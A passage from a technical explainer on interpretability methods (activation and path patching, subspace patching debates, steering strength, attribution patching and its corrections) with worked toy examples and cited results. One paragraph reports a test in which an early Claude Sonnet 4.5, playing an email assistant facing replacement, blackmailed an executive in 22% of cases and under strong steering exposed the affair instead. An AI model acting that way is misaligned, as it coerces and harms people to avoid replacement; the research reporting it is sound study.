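Ranking heads by the noising effect undervalues those whose function other heads can also perform. Head 9.9 falls from 1st under denoising to 12th under noising, and head 9.6 falls from 2nd to 142nd. Four backup heads that behave like name movers fall from between 4th and 12th to between 15th and 128th.

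Ranking heads by PIE alone leaves out the interaction term, which noising includes, so it undervalues heads that only work together with others. Nine heads in the circuit help detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them that high, head 5.5 in 19th place. These nine heads affect the answer by causing later heads to avoid the repeated name, and the corrupted prompt has no repeated name to avoid. A circuit built from the PIE ranking would therefore omit most of them, even though it would include the heads that write the correct name.

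The sign of INT doesn't identify a head's role either. It is positive for both head 5.5, which helps more in the clean run than in the corrupted run, and head 10.7, which does less harm in the clean run. Researchers have to patch components in combination to find out which others a head depends on. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated head 8.6 first, for example, the harm from head 10.7 fell from 1.25 to 0.62.

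The effect of a whole group of heads can also change sign. Ablating the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit therefore raised the logit difference by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, although it lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact. These heads push the output toward the right name when the circuit is intact and away from it when the circuit is ablated, and a researcher who tested them in only one state would miss the change.

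### Patching only part of an activation

In the experiments so far, a patch replaces a component's whole activation. Subspace patching replaces only its value along one or more chosen directions. For a direction v of length one, the patched activation is:

patched activation = original activation + (p_source − p_original) × v

p_source and p_original are the projections of the source and original activations onto v. Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer in the intended way.

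Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can work through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. They give the example of a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first unit is disconnected, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, since it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third transmits the input to the output. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch succeeds completely without changing the third unit, because the variation in the disconnected unit has made the dormant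 one nonzero.

An MLP layer's activations can change in many directions without affecting its output. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output.

Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on IOI with pairs of prompts that mention the two names in opposite orders. They used DAS to find directions that represent the names' positions, then patched along them to make the model prefer the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

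| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Share of patches that produced the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
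| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, patching along the learned direction moves the model towards the wrong name, while patching the whole layer moves it slightly towards the right one. The learned direction also loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, as expected from the argument. The researchers found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so finding a direction that works is not evidence that the layer learned to represent position. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect in the same tests, and the researchers accept it as a faithful representation.

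They also consider whether the MLP really contains two representations of position whose effects normally cancel, with the patch changing only one. They find this implausible because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information over many units. They see no reason to expect a real representation to avoid directions that later layers ignore, because inputs naturally cause variation in those directions too.

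They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, the accepted direction is the third unit, (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so by the test, the accepted direction would also be an illusion.

This calculation depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length one, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length makes the output 5 again. (Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic doesn't support this.) The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network. The toy example shows how a dormant pathway can work, but only the experiments can provide evidence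 that this happens in real models.

Wu and colleagues consider those experiments weak. The MLP direction produced the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the logit difference can fall by about half without changing the model's answer, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues respond to this type of objection in their paper. They say that several components usually share a task, so three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

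The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only produce one particular answer. The IOI directions don't have this problem, because the researchers tested them on new names, objects and sentence templates. Wu and colleagues also reproduced the main IOI pattern, with a success rate of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. The two groups agree on much of the data and differ mostly over whether an effect that doesn't occur in normal runs counts as an explanation of the model.

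Later work has looked for ways to recognize such effects. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) argues that comparing the effect of a subspace patch with that of a whole-activation patch is not enough. In the toy network, the two patches have exactly the same effect, and in the residual stream, patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger effect than patching the whole stream. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that dormant directions by definition don't vary across normal inputs, so a patch that changes them puts the network in an unusual state. Researchers can check for this by comparing the patched activations with those from ordinary prompts.

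Another precaution is to choose directions without optimizing for the effect of the patch. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) selects subspaces that vary almost independently of one another, so combining values from two inputs is less likely to create an abnormal activation. It also patches in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, because everything earlier layers add at a position must pass through it.

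## How can one change push the output up and down at once?

An activation can affect the output by several routes, and these routes can have opposite signs. Suppose a is the activation of a unit in a small network with this output:

output = 2a − 3 × max(0, a − 1)

The unit itself adds 2a to the output. A later neuron takes a as input, stays at zero until a reaches 1, and then subtracts 3 from the output for each further increase of 1 in a.

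| a | Added by the unit | Added by the later neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | −6 | 0 |

Raising a from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the output, and raising it from 1 to 3 subtracts 2. A researcher who compares only a = 0 with a = 3 finds no effect, although each route has changed the output by 6. The gradient doesn't give a single direction either, because it is 2 when a is below 1 and −1 when a is above 1.

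### Direct, indirect and total effects

The total effect of a change combines its direct effect with its **indirect effect**, the part that passes through other components, which statisticians call mediators. For the move from 0 to 3, the direct effect is 6, the indirect effect is −6, and the total effect is 0.

Statisticians call mediation inconsistent when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. For example, exercise burns energy, which lowers a person's weight, but it may also increase their appetite, which raises it. If the two effects roughly cancel, a study will find that exercise doesn't change weight. A researcher who looks for mediators only after finding a total effect would not look for any in this case.

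Head 9.6 in GPT-2 Small behaves similarly. When its output is replaced on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, the effect reverses if later heads can respond to the change. Copy suppression is one likely cause, because a head that promotes a name also gives later heads more to suppress.

The direct and indirect effects add up neatly in the first example because the two terms are separate. Suppose instead that the later neuron, with activation b = max(0, a − 1), scales down what the unit writes:

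output = a × (2 − b)

At a = 3, b is 2 and the output is 0, so the total effect of moving from 0 to 3 is again zero. The split between direct and indirect now depends on where we hold b:

- If b stays at 0, its value before the change, the direct effect is 3 × 2 = 6 and the indirect effect is −6.
- If b stays at 2, its value after the change, the direct effect is 3 × 0 = 0 and so is the indirect effect.

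Both splits are correct. This interaction makes noising and denoising give different results, and it makes a direct effect hard to interpret unless the researcher states the values at which the mediators were held.

### Path patching

Path patching measures one route at a time. Ordinary activation patching changes a component's output for everything that reads it, while path patching changes it for only one reader. To test the route from a sender to a receiver, a researcher can proceed as follows:

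1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save all the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's corrupted activation. Hold everything between the sender and the receiver at its clean value, and save the receiver's new activation.
3. Run the clean prompt once more with only the receiver set to that new activation, and let everything after it recompute.

The difference between the ordinary clean run and the last run is the effect of that route. If the receiver is the output itself, the second step already gives the direct effect. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the attention heads that write the answer in the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

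In the first example, let a be 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| What gets the corrupted value of a | Output | Effect (clean minus patched) |
|---|---|---|
| The output only | −6 | 6 |
| The later neuron only | 6 | −6 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row corresponds to ordinary patching, which finds nothing.

A transformer usually has too many routes to test one by one, because a route can pass through or skip each later block. The first block of GPT-2 Small has 23 blocks after it, which gives 2²³ routes, or about 8.4 million, even before we divide the blocks into heads and neurons. Researchers therefore test a few chosen routes or large groups of them. Like a single unit, a group can have an effect near zero because the effects of the routes inside it cancel.

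### Disinhibition

A unit can also raise the output by silencing another unit that was holding it down. Neuroscientists call this disinhibition. Suppose a model refuses to answer by default, and a feature k that responds to familiar names inhibits the refusal unit r:

r = max(0, 2 − k)

lead of the answer over a refusal = 1 − 3r

For an unfamiliar name, k is 0 and r is 2, so the lead is −5 and the model refuses. For a familiar name with k = 2, the refusal unit falls to 0, the lead rises to 1 and the model answers. The two negative links combine to raise the lead by 6.

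Feature k does not write directly towards the answer, so direct logit attribution gives it a score of zero. Its effect also stops growing once r is zero, so raising k from 2 to 4 changes nothing. Ablating r at that point changes nothing either. A researcher who ablates the refusal unit only on prompts with familiar names would conclude that it does nothing, although the same ablation on unfamiliar names raises the lead by 6.

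Anthropic described a case like this in 2025, using attribution graphs, which trace how features in a model influence one another. Features for known entities switch off the model's default refusal to answer. The model can therefore give a more confident answer because the refusal is weaker, even when the evidence for that answer hasn't increased.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already used sparse autoencoders to find related directions. Some are active for people or films that the model can recall facts about, and others for names it doesn't recognize. Steering along these directions made a chat model refuse to answer questions about known entities, or invent facts about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The invented facts fit the disinhibition account, because removing a refusal doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

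However, steering measures the total effect of all routes, and there is at least one other. Ferrando and colleagues also found that these directions disrupt later attention heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt. To separate the routes, a researcher could steer while holding the refusal features at their original values. Any remaining change in the output must come through other routes.

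### Weak and strong pushes

Steering means adding a chosen vector v to the residual stream while the model runs:

steered stream = stream + α × v

The number α is the steering strength. Researchers often compute v as the model's average activation on texts that show a behaviour, minus its average on texts that don't. Raising α shows how the effect depends on the size of the change, as raising a did in the first example.

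A moderate push and a strong one can produce different behaviours. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test on an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced, and it learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed in 22% of cases across a set of such scenarios.

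A moderate push along a vector for anger made blackmail more common. With a strong push, the model instead exposed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. The post gives no rates for either push. A chart of the blackmail rate alone could suggest that a strong push calms the model, when the model had actually switched to a different harmful action.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a similar change for one of five traits, eagerness to use tools. Steering towards this trait made performance worse at intermediate strengths but led to a new, stable kind of output at high strengths. For two other traits, autonomy and deference, the effect grew with strength until the output collapsed.

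The paper concludes that coherence depends on the direction of a push as well as its size. Part of its evidence is that the model stayed coherent with the autonomy vector at a strength of 3 but not with the deference vector at the same strength. But the deference vector is 2.7 times as long, so the same strength gives a much larger push, and this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of direction.

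Many curves that rise and then fall have a simpler explanation, which is that strong steering makes the model's answers incoherent. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to writing styles, at strengths from 1 to 20. Another model scored how clearly each answer showed the behaviour. The scores usually peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while the coherence and relevance of the answers dropped throughout and approached zero at high strengths. Incoherent text gets a low score for almost any trait, so the fall doesn't show that the steering vector started to promote the opposite behaviour.

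A falling curve can also stay above its starting point. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), accuracy on two reasoning tests improved with steering strength until it began to fall at 0.5, the highest value tested. A broad range of strengths still did better than no steering. The drop at 0.5 means that accuracy was lower than at the previous strength, which does not imply that steering harmed the model.

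Not every steering effect reverses as the push gets stronger. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports effects that grew steadily with strength, although the models' output collapsed when the push was too strong.

### Why one word can fall while its concept rises

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer a mathematical explanation for some of these curves. For each token, they define M as its average log-probability on texts with the target concept minus its average on texts without it. In their simplified model, steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

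Consider an invented vocabulary of three words, steered towards anger, in which M is 0 for "calm", 1 for "angry" and 2 for "furious":

| Strength α | "calm" | "angry" | "furious" | Both anger words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 57.4% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 97.5% |

"Angry" becomes more likely until α reaches about 2.25, then less likely as "furious" gains probability. A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M of the model's current predictions. Stronger steering raises that average until it exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. Someone who measured only "angry" would see the effect reverse, even though the combined probability of anger words rises throughout.

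The theory assumes that each concept is a separate set of tokens, that the model has learned its training data perfectly, and that no layers follow the steered one. Despite these strong assumptions, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted rise and fall for most of the concept-related tokens they tracked in 11 language models. They also used another model to judge whether generated texts showed the concept. The share of texts that did mostly kept rising with α, with exceptions where punctuation became the most likely next token.

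They also found that near α = 0, the loss on ordinary text rises approximately with α² whether the push is positive or negative, so we can't infer the sign of the push from a rise in loss. At very high strengths, they found that the added vector dominates the normalized stream and the next-token prediction stops depending on the prompt. We can therefore learn from an extreme push which tokens the vector promotes, but little about how the model uses that direction in normal text.

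### Opposite effects on different prompts

A steering vector applied at a fixed strength may promote a behaviour on one prompt and suppress it on another. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors on 40 multiple-choice datasets with two chat models. They varied the strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how fast the logit of the answer showing the behaviour rose relative to that of the alternative. On some prompts, this relative logit fell as the strength increased, which they call anti-steerability. In several datasets, this happened on almost half of the prompts.

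In a follow-up, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used 36 datasets and one of the same models, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They built steering vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. The average effect was positive for all seven, but the output moved the wrong way on about a third of the test prompts. That share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. At 50%, the vector may have little to do with the behaviour, since we would expect an unrelated vector to push the output up on roughly half the prompts and down on the rest.

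Part of the variation is systematic. Tan and colleagues found that a vector's effect often depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", although they had balanced these in the training data. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the logit difference through the behaviour itself and also shifts it by 2 towards the letter B. The logit difference then rises by 3 when B is the desired answer and falls by 1 when A is. Over a balanced dataset, the letter's effect cancels and the average change is 1, but the vector still lowers the logit difference on half the prompts.

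For each training question, Braun and colleagues also subtracted the activations for the undesired answer from those for the desired one. They found that steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions across questions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis with largely the same experiments, Braun (2025) concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for some behaviours. Both studies measured logits for short, fixed answers, so the shares could differ for longer text. A negative shift also does not necessarily change which answer the model chooses.

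### Instructions not to use a word

An instruction such as "Do not use the word Paris" both forbids a word and mentions it, so it could make the word less likely or more likely to appear. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied such instructions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 prompts that each have an obvious one-word answer. The figures here come from a revised version, which corrects several errors in the January 2026 original and repeats every experiment.

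Rana first measured the word's probability without the instruction, then added the instruction and sampled 16 answers per prompt. The word still appeared in 5% of answers when its initial probability was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was 80% or more.

For the remaining analysis, Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes. The instruction changed the word's probability very differently in the two groups:

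| Probability without the instruction | Change in successes | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | −0.90 | −0.19 |
| Below 20% | −0.02 | +0.41 |

Some of this gap follows from the definition, since a failure requires the word to be likely despite the instruction. But a failure can occur without the instruction raising the word's probability. The instruction raised it in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, the instruction clearly lowered the probability, but not by enough. The evidence therefore supports both effects, with too little suppression a more common problem than an increase.

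To see where in the network this happens, Rana converted the residual stream after each of the 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, into token probabilities. The forbidden word's probability stayed close to zero until layer 21 in every group. For words with a starting probability of 80% or more, it then rose to 86% by the last layer in failures, while in successes it peaked around layer 25 and ended at 22%.

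Direct logit attribution shows opposing contributions in these late layers. For the same likely words, the last layer contributed the following to the forbidden word's logit:

| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| MLP | +9.7 | +12.4 |

In both groups, attention lowered the word's logit and the MLP raised it. Successes and failures differed in the size of these contributions rather than their direction, and the difference was much larger for the MLP. Even in successes, the last layer as a whole added about 8.5 to the word's logit, so that logit alone doesn't explain the outcome.

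Rana then ran 250 of the prompts with the instruction, but replaced the residual stream at the position just before the answer with its value from the run without it. The table shows how the word's probability changed, depending on the layer after which Rana made the replacement:

| | Layers 0–17 | Layers 18–19 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | Less than 0.01 either way | +0.01 to +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
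| Failures | Less than 0.01 either way | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

In successes, patching out the instruction's influence brought the word back, so the instruction had suppressed it. In failures, the same patch made the word less likely, so on average the instruction had promoted it in this sample. Averaged over both groups, the effect at layers 24 and 25 is only about −0.05.

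Patching the stream after the last layer reproduces the output of the run without the instruction, so that result restates the change in probability and isn't independent evidence about the mechanism. The sample contains equal numbers of prompts from five ranges of initial probability, whereas 438 of all 624 failures involved words that started at 80% or more. For those words, the instruction usually helped, but too little, so the negative patching effects overstate how often the instruction itself causes the failure.

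Attention to the forbidden word does not explain the failures well. At the position before the answer, the model attended more to that word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found a related pattern across layers in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained classifiers to detect a concept from the model's activations and excluded answers that explicitly produced the forbidden concept. At the last token of the prompt, the concept was easier to detect when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt left it out. The difference peaked in the first four layers and then shrank. The prompt's mention of the concept could partly explain this difference, although the concept was also easier to detect when the prompt forbade it through an indirect description. These results are correlational,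 so they don't establish that the model used this information to choose its words.

### A near-zero average effect

If an intervention barely changes the chosen metric on average across a set of prompts, we can expect the same intervention, at the same size, to have little average effect on that metric for similar prompts. The component may still affect the output, because its effects may cancel between routes or between prompts.

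An average over components can also hide opposing changes. Ramnauth and Scassellati expected the model to pay more attention to a concept when a prompt forbade it than when a prompt only mentioned it. Averaged over all heads, attention to the forbidden concept was slightly lower. Yet some heads in the middle layers paid more attention to it, and for head 4 in layer 14 the increase was 0.068, with a 95% interval from 0.061 to 0.076. That estimate is probably somewhat too high, because it is the largest increase among many heads, but the interval is far from zero. Changing these heads' attention and measuring the output would show whether they promote the concept or help the model avoid it.

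A researcher can first check the effect on each prompt separately. If the effects are large but differ in sign, they partly cancel in the average. It also helps to compare them with the effects of a random vector of the same length, since almost any disturbance will push some outputs up and others down. If the intended vector changes the outputs on individual prompts no more than the random one does, the variation may have little to do with the concept.

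Even if the effect is close to zero on every prompt, there may be opposing routes, as in the first example at a = 3. Trying several strengths would show the peak at a = 1, and path patching would show the two contributions. A unit may also have no effect on these prompts because another unit is already silent, as the refusal unit is for familiar names, so it helps to include prompts on which that other unit is active.

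When effects vary between prompts, it is safer to group the prompts by something known before the intervention, such as the label of the desired answer or the word's initial probability. Grouping them by whether the intervention succeeded will produce a difference between the groups even if the variation is random.

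## When does a gradient estimate get an effect's sign wrong?

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component, which is too slow for a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects from a gradient. The gradient gives only the slope at the activation's original value. The estimate therefore has the wrong sign if the output starts moving in one direction but reverses and passes its starting level before the activation reaches its patched value. The sign can also be wrong if the estimate is a small total left after large positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

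### How attribution patching works

Attribution patching treats the network as if it were linear around the original run:

estimated effect = gradient × δ

δ is the patched activation minus the original one, and the gradient is the slope of the metric with respect to the activation. For a vector, we multiply δ and the gradient entry by entry and add the products.

The method needs one forward pass for each of the two prompts and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all activations at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than exactly patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Neurons far outnumber attention heads, and exact patching would need a run for each neuron at each position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion such combinations for a 1,024-token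 prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Nanda recommends using gradient estimates to find components worth testing, but not to replace the tests. In GPT-2 Small, the estimates worked well for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and badly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer.

### A patch that goes past the peak

The function M(a) = 4a − a², which we used earlier for gradient × input, shows how the sign can fail. Suppose a is 0 in the original run, where the slope is 4:

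| δ | Estimate | Second-order term | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | −9 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | −25 | −5 |

The output peaks at a = 2 and returns to its starting value at a = 4. A larger patch lowers the output below that value, but the estimate keeps growing. The second-order term is half the second derivative times δ². The second derivative here is −2, so the term is −δ². Adding it to the estimate gives the exact effect because this function has no higher-order terms.

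The estimate also depends on where we compute the slope. At a = 5 the slope is −6, so the estimate for the same change is −30, which has the right sign but is six times too large. At the midpoint, 2.5, the slope is −1 and the estimate equals the true effect, −5. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that midpoint gradients gave estimates close to the measured effect at the readout position. However, each component's midpoint gradient requires a separate run with only that component moved halfway.

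### A reversal in a robot model

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found gradient estimates with the opposite sign to the measured effects in π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They reversed the directions in the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right", then restored the original activations one layer at a time. Their metric was the error in the predicted movement, so a negative effect means that restoring the layer helped.

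In four layers, exact patching gave effects of roughly −0.05 to −0.35, while the gradient estimates ranged from about 0.0002 to 0.0013. The estimates were much too small in magnitude and had the wrong sign. The researchers suggest that a threshold or saturation in the network could explain this.

In one robot model, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was only 0.089 across the layers and instruction changes tested, but in a second, GR00T N1.7, it was 0.946. Good agreement in one model is therefore weak evidence that the method will work in another.

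### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components and proposed a fix for each. They call the improved method AtP\*.

The first problem comes from the softmax that turns an attention head's scores into weights. If one score is much higher than the others, its weight is close to one, and a small change in the score barely affects the weight. A large change can still move the attention elsewhere.

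Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the first position's score leads by 6. That position's weight is 0.998, and the slope of the weight with respect to the lead is only 0.0025. Patching an earlier component lowers the lead by 8, to −2. Based on the gradient, the weight should fall by 0.02, but it actually falls by 0.88.

The predicted change in the weight has the right sign, but the estimate for the whole patch may not. If each unit of weight adds 3 to the logit difference, and the patch also adds 0.5 directly, we get:

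- Estimate: 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44
- True effect: 0.5 − 2.63 = −2.13

The fix applies to patches of a head's queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products give the scores. It recomputes the softmax with the patched vector and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In the example, it would give the right value, −2.63, for a patch of the head's query. It wouldn't correct the estimate for the earlier component, because that component's gradient still passes through the flat part of the softmax.

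### Cancelling gradients

The second problem arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component looks unimportant. If it overestimates by 20%, the estimate is −0.8, which has the wrong sign.

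The fix, GradDrop, runs the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. It then sums the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

Suppose the component with the estimate of 0.1 is in the first of five layers, and its indirect effect runs through the fourth. Dropping the fourth layer gives an estimate of 10, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other three gives 0.1. These five estimates sum to 10.3, and dividing by 4 gives a final score of about 2.6, which is large enough to draw attention to the component.

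That score differs from the size of the true effect, which is 1, and doesn't indicate the effect's sign. Kramár and colleagues deliberately study only magnitude. They use the scores to decide which components to patch first, and the exact patch then gives the sign.

They also checked whether cancellation explained the misranking of the three neurons that GradDrop corrected most clearly in one test. The direct effects of two were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as we would expect if an indirect effect cancelled most of the direct one. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because this kind of cancellation often depends on the prompt.

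### An early comparison

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to edges, the connections between pairs of components. They compared its estimates with exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. A straight line fitted to the results accounted for only 27% of the variance (R² = 0.27). Its slope was 0.531, so they concluded that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects.

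For one outlier, the edge was moved gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The logit difference rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the total rise, as it does for δ = 3 in the table above.

Edge attribution patching nevertheless recovered known circuits better overall than the slower method it was compared with. Edge attribution patching ranked edges by absolute score, so an edge with a large effect could rank high even if its estimate had the wrong sign.

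The choice of metric can also make attribution patching fail completely. KL divergence from the clean output is at its minimum, zero, in the clean run, so every gradient there is zero. Attribution patching from that run would score every component zero.

### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term to the estimate:

corrected estimate = gradient × δ + ½ δᵀHδ

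H is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. An activation with 1,000 entries has a Hessian with a million, but we only need its product with δ:

1. Run the backward pass to get the gradient, and keep the record of how the program computed it.
2. Multiply the gradient by δ to get a single number, and differentiate that number again. The result is the Hessian-vector product, Hδ.
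3. Multiply Hδ by δ and halve the result.

This takes about three times as long as ordinary attribution patching. The table shows the median error, relative to exact patching, for different parts of Pythia-410M:

| Activation | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
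| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

The original estimate was good for attention heads and for neurons patched after the activation function. Patching a neuron before its activation function adds another nonlinear step, which makes the gradient estimate much less accurate.

A correction that uses only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function would take less compute. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with local curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction. The later layers also affect the curvature of the response to a patch, so we can't predict the error from the patched neuron alone.

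The correction takes little compute because one Hessian-vector product covers all components, but each component's part of that product can include interactions with other components. Suppose the output is x × y, and a patch changes x or y from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone has no effect, since the other is still 0, but the shared product would give each a correction of 0.5. To isolate one component exactly, a researcher has to set δ to zero everywhere else and repeat the second backward pass.

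### The reliability score

The correction also indicates when to distrust the original estimate. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, for which lower is better:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

The score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate. For M(a) = 4a − a², it is 0.25 at δ = 1, 0.75 at δ = 3 and 1.25 at δ = 5. If the correction and the estimate have opposite signs, they cancel at a score of 1, and above 1 the correction reverses the estimate's sign. Near 1, a small higher-order term can determine the sign.

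A high score doesn't always mean a reversal, because the formula ignores the sign of the correction. For M(a) = 4a + a², a patch of δ = 5 also has a score of 1.25. But the correction is +25, so the true effect is 45 and the original estimate of 20 had the right sign.

For head 4.11 of GPT-2 Small, which belongs to the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the gradient estimate had the right sign but was too small by a factor of 4.4. The estimated effect was 0.174 and the true effect was 0.765, so the head ranked 27th instead of 7th. Its score was 1.32, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.404.

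Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only components with a score of at least 0.3. They tested this in three models:

| Model | Components flagged | Reduction in median error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.0% | 30.1% |

A flagged estimate can still have the right sign, because a correction of 30% is too small to reverse it. The share of estimates flagged also depends on the sample. In another test on Pythia-410M, with 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons, the same threshold flagged 40%. It flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of the estimates it flagged were not that far off.

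### When the correction overshoots

The second-order term is itself local, because it uses the curvature at the original activation. A large patch can take the activation to where the curvature is different. The function M(a) = a − a² + a³/3 never falls, but for a patch from 0 to 2 the correction reverses a sign that was right:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2 |
| Corrected estimate | −2 |
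| Corrected estimate in four steps | 0.5 |
| True effect | 0.67 |

The four-step version divides the patch into equal parts and computes a new gradient and curvature at the start of each. This resembles Integrated Gradients with a curvature term added at every step.

Zhang and Wang saw such an overshoot in Pythia-410M on IOI. For the five heads with the largest true effects, they measured the average error as a share of the range of true effects. One correction raised this error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. Smaller steps don't always help much. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps lowered the error only from 53% to 49%.

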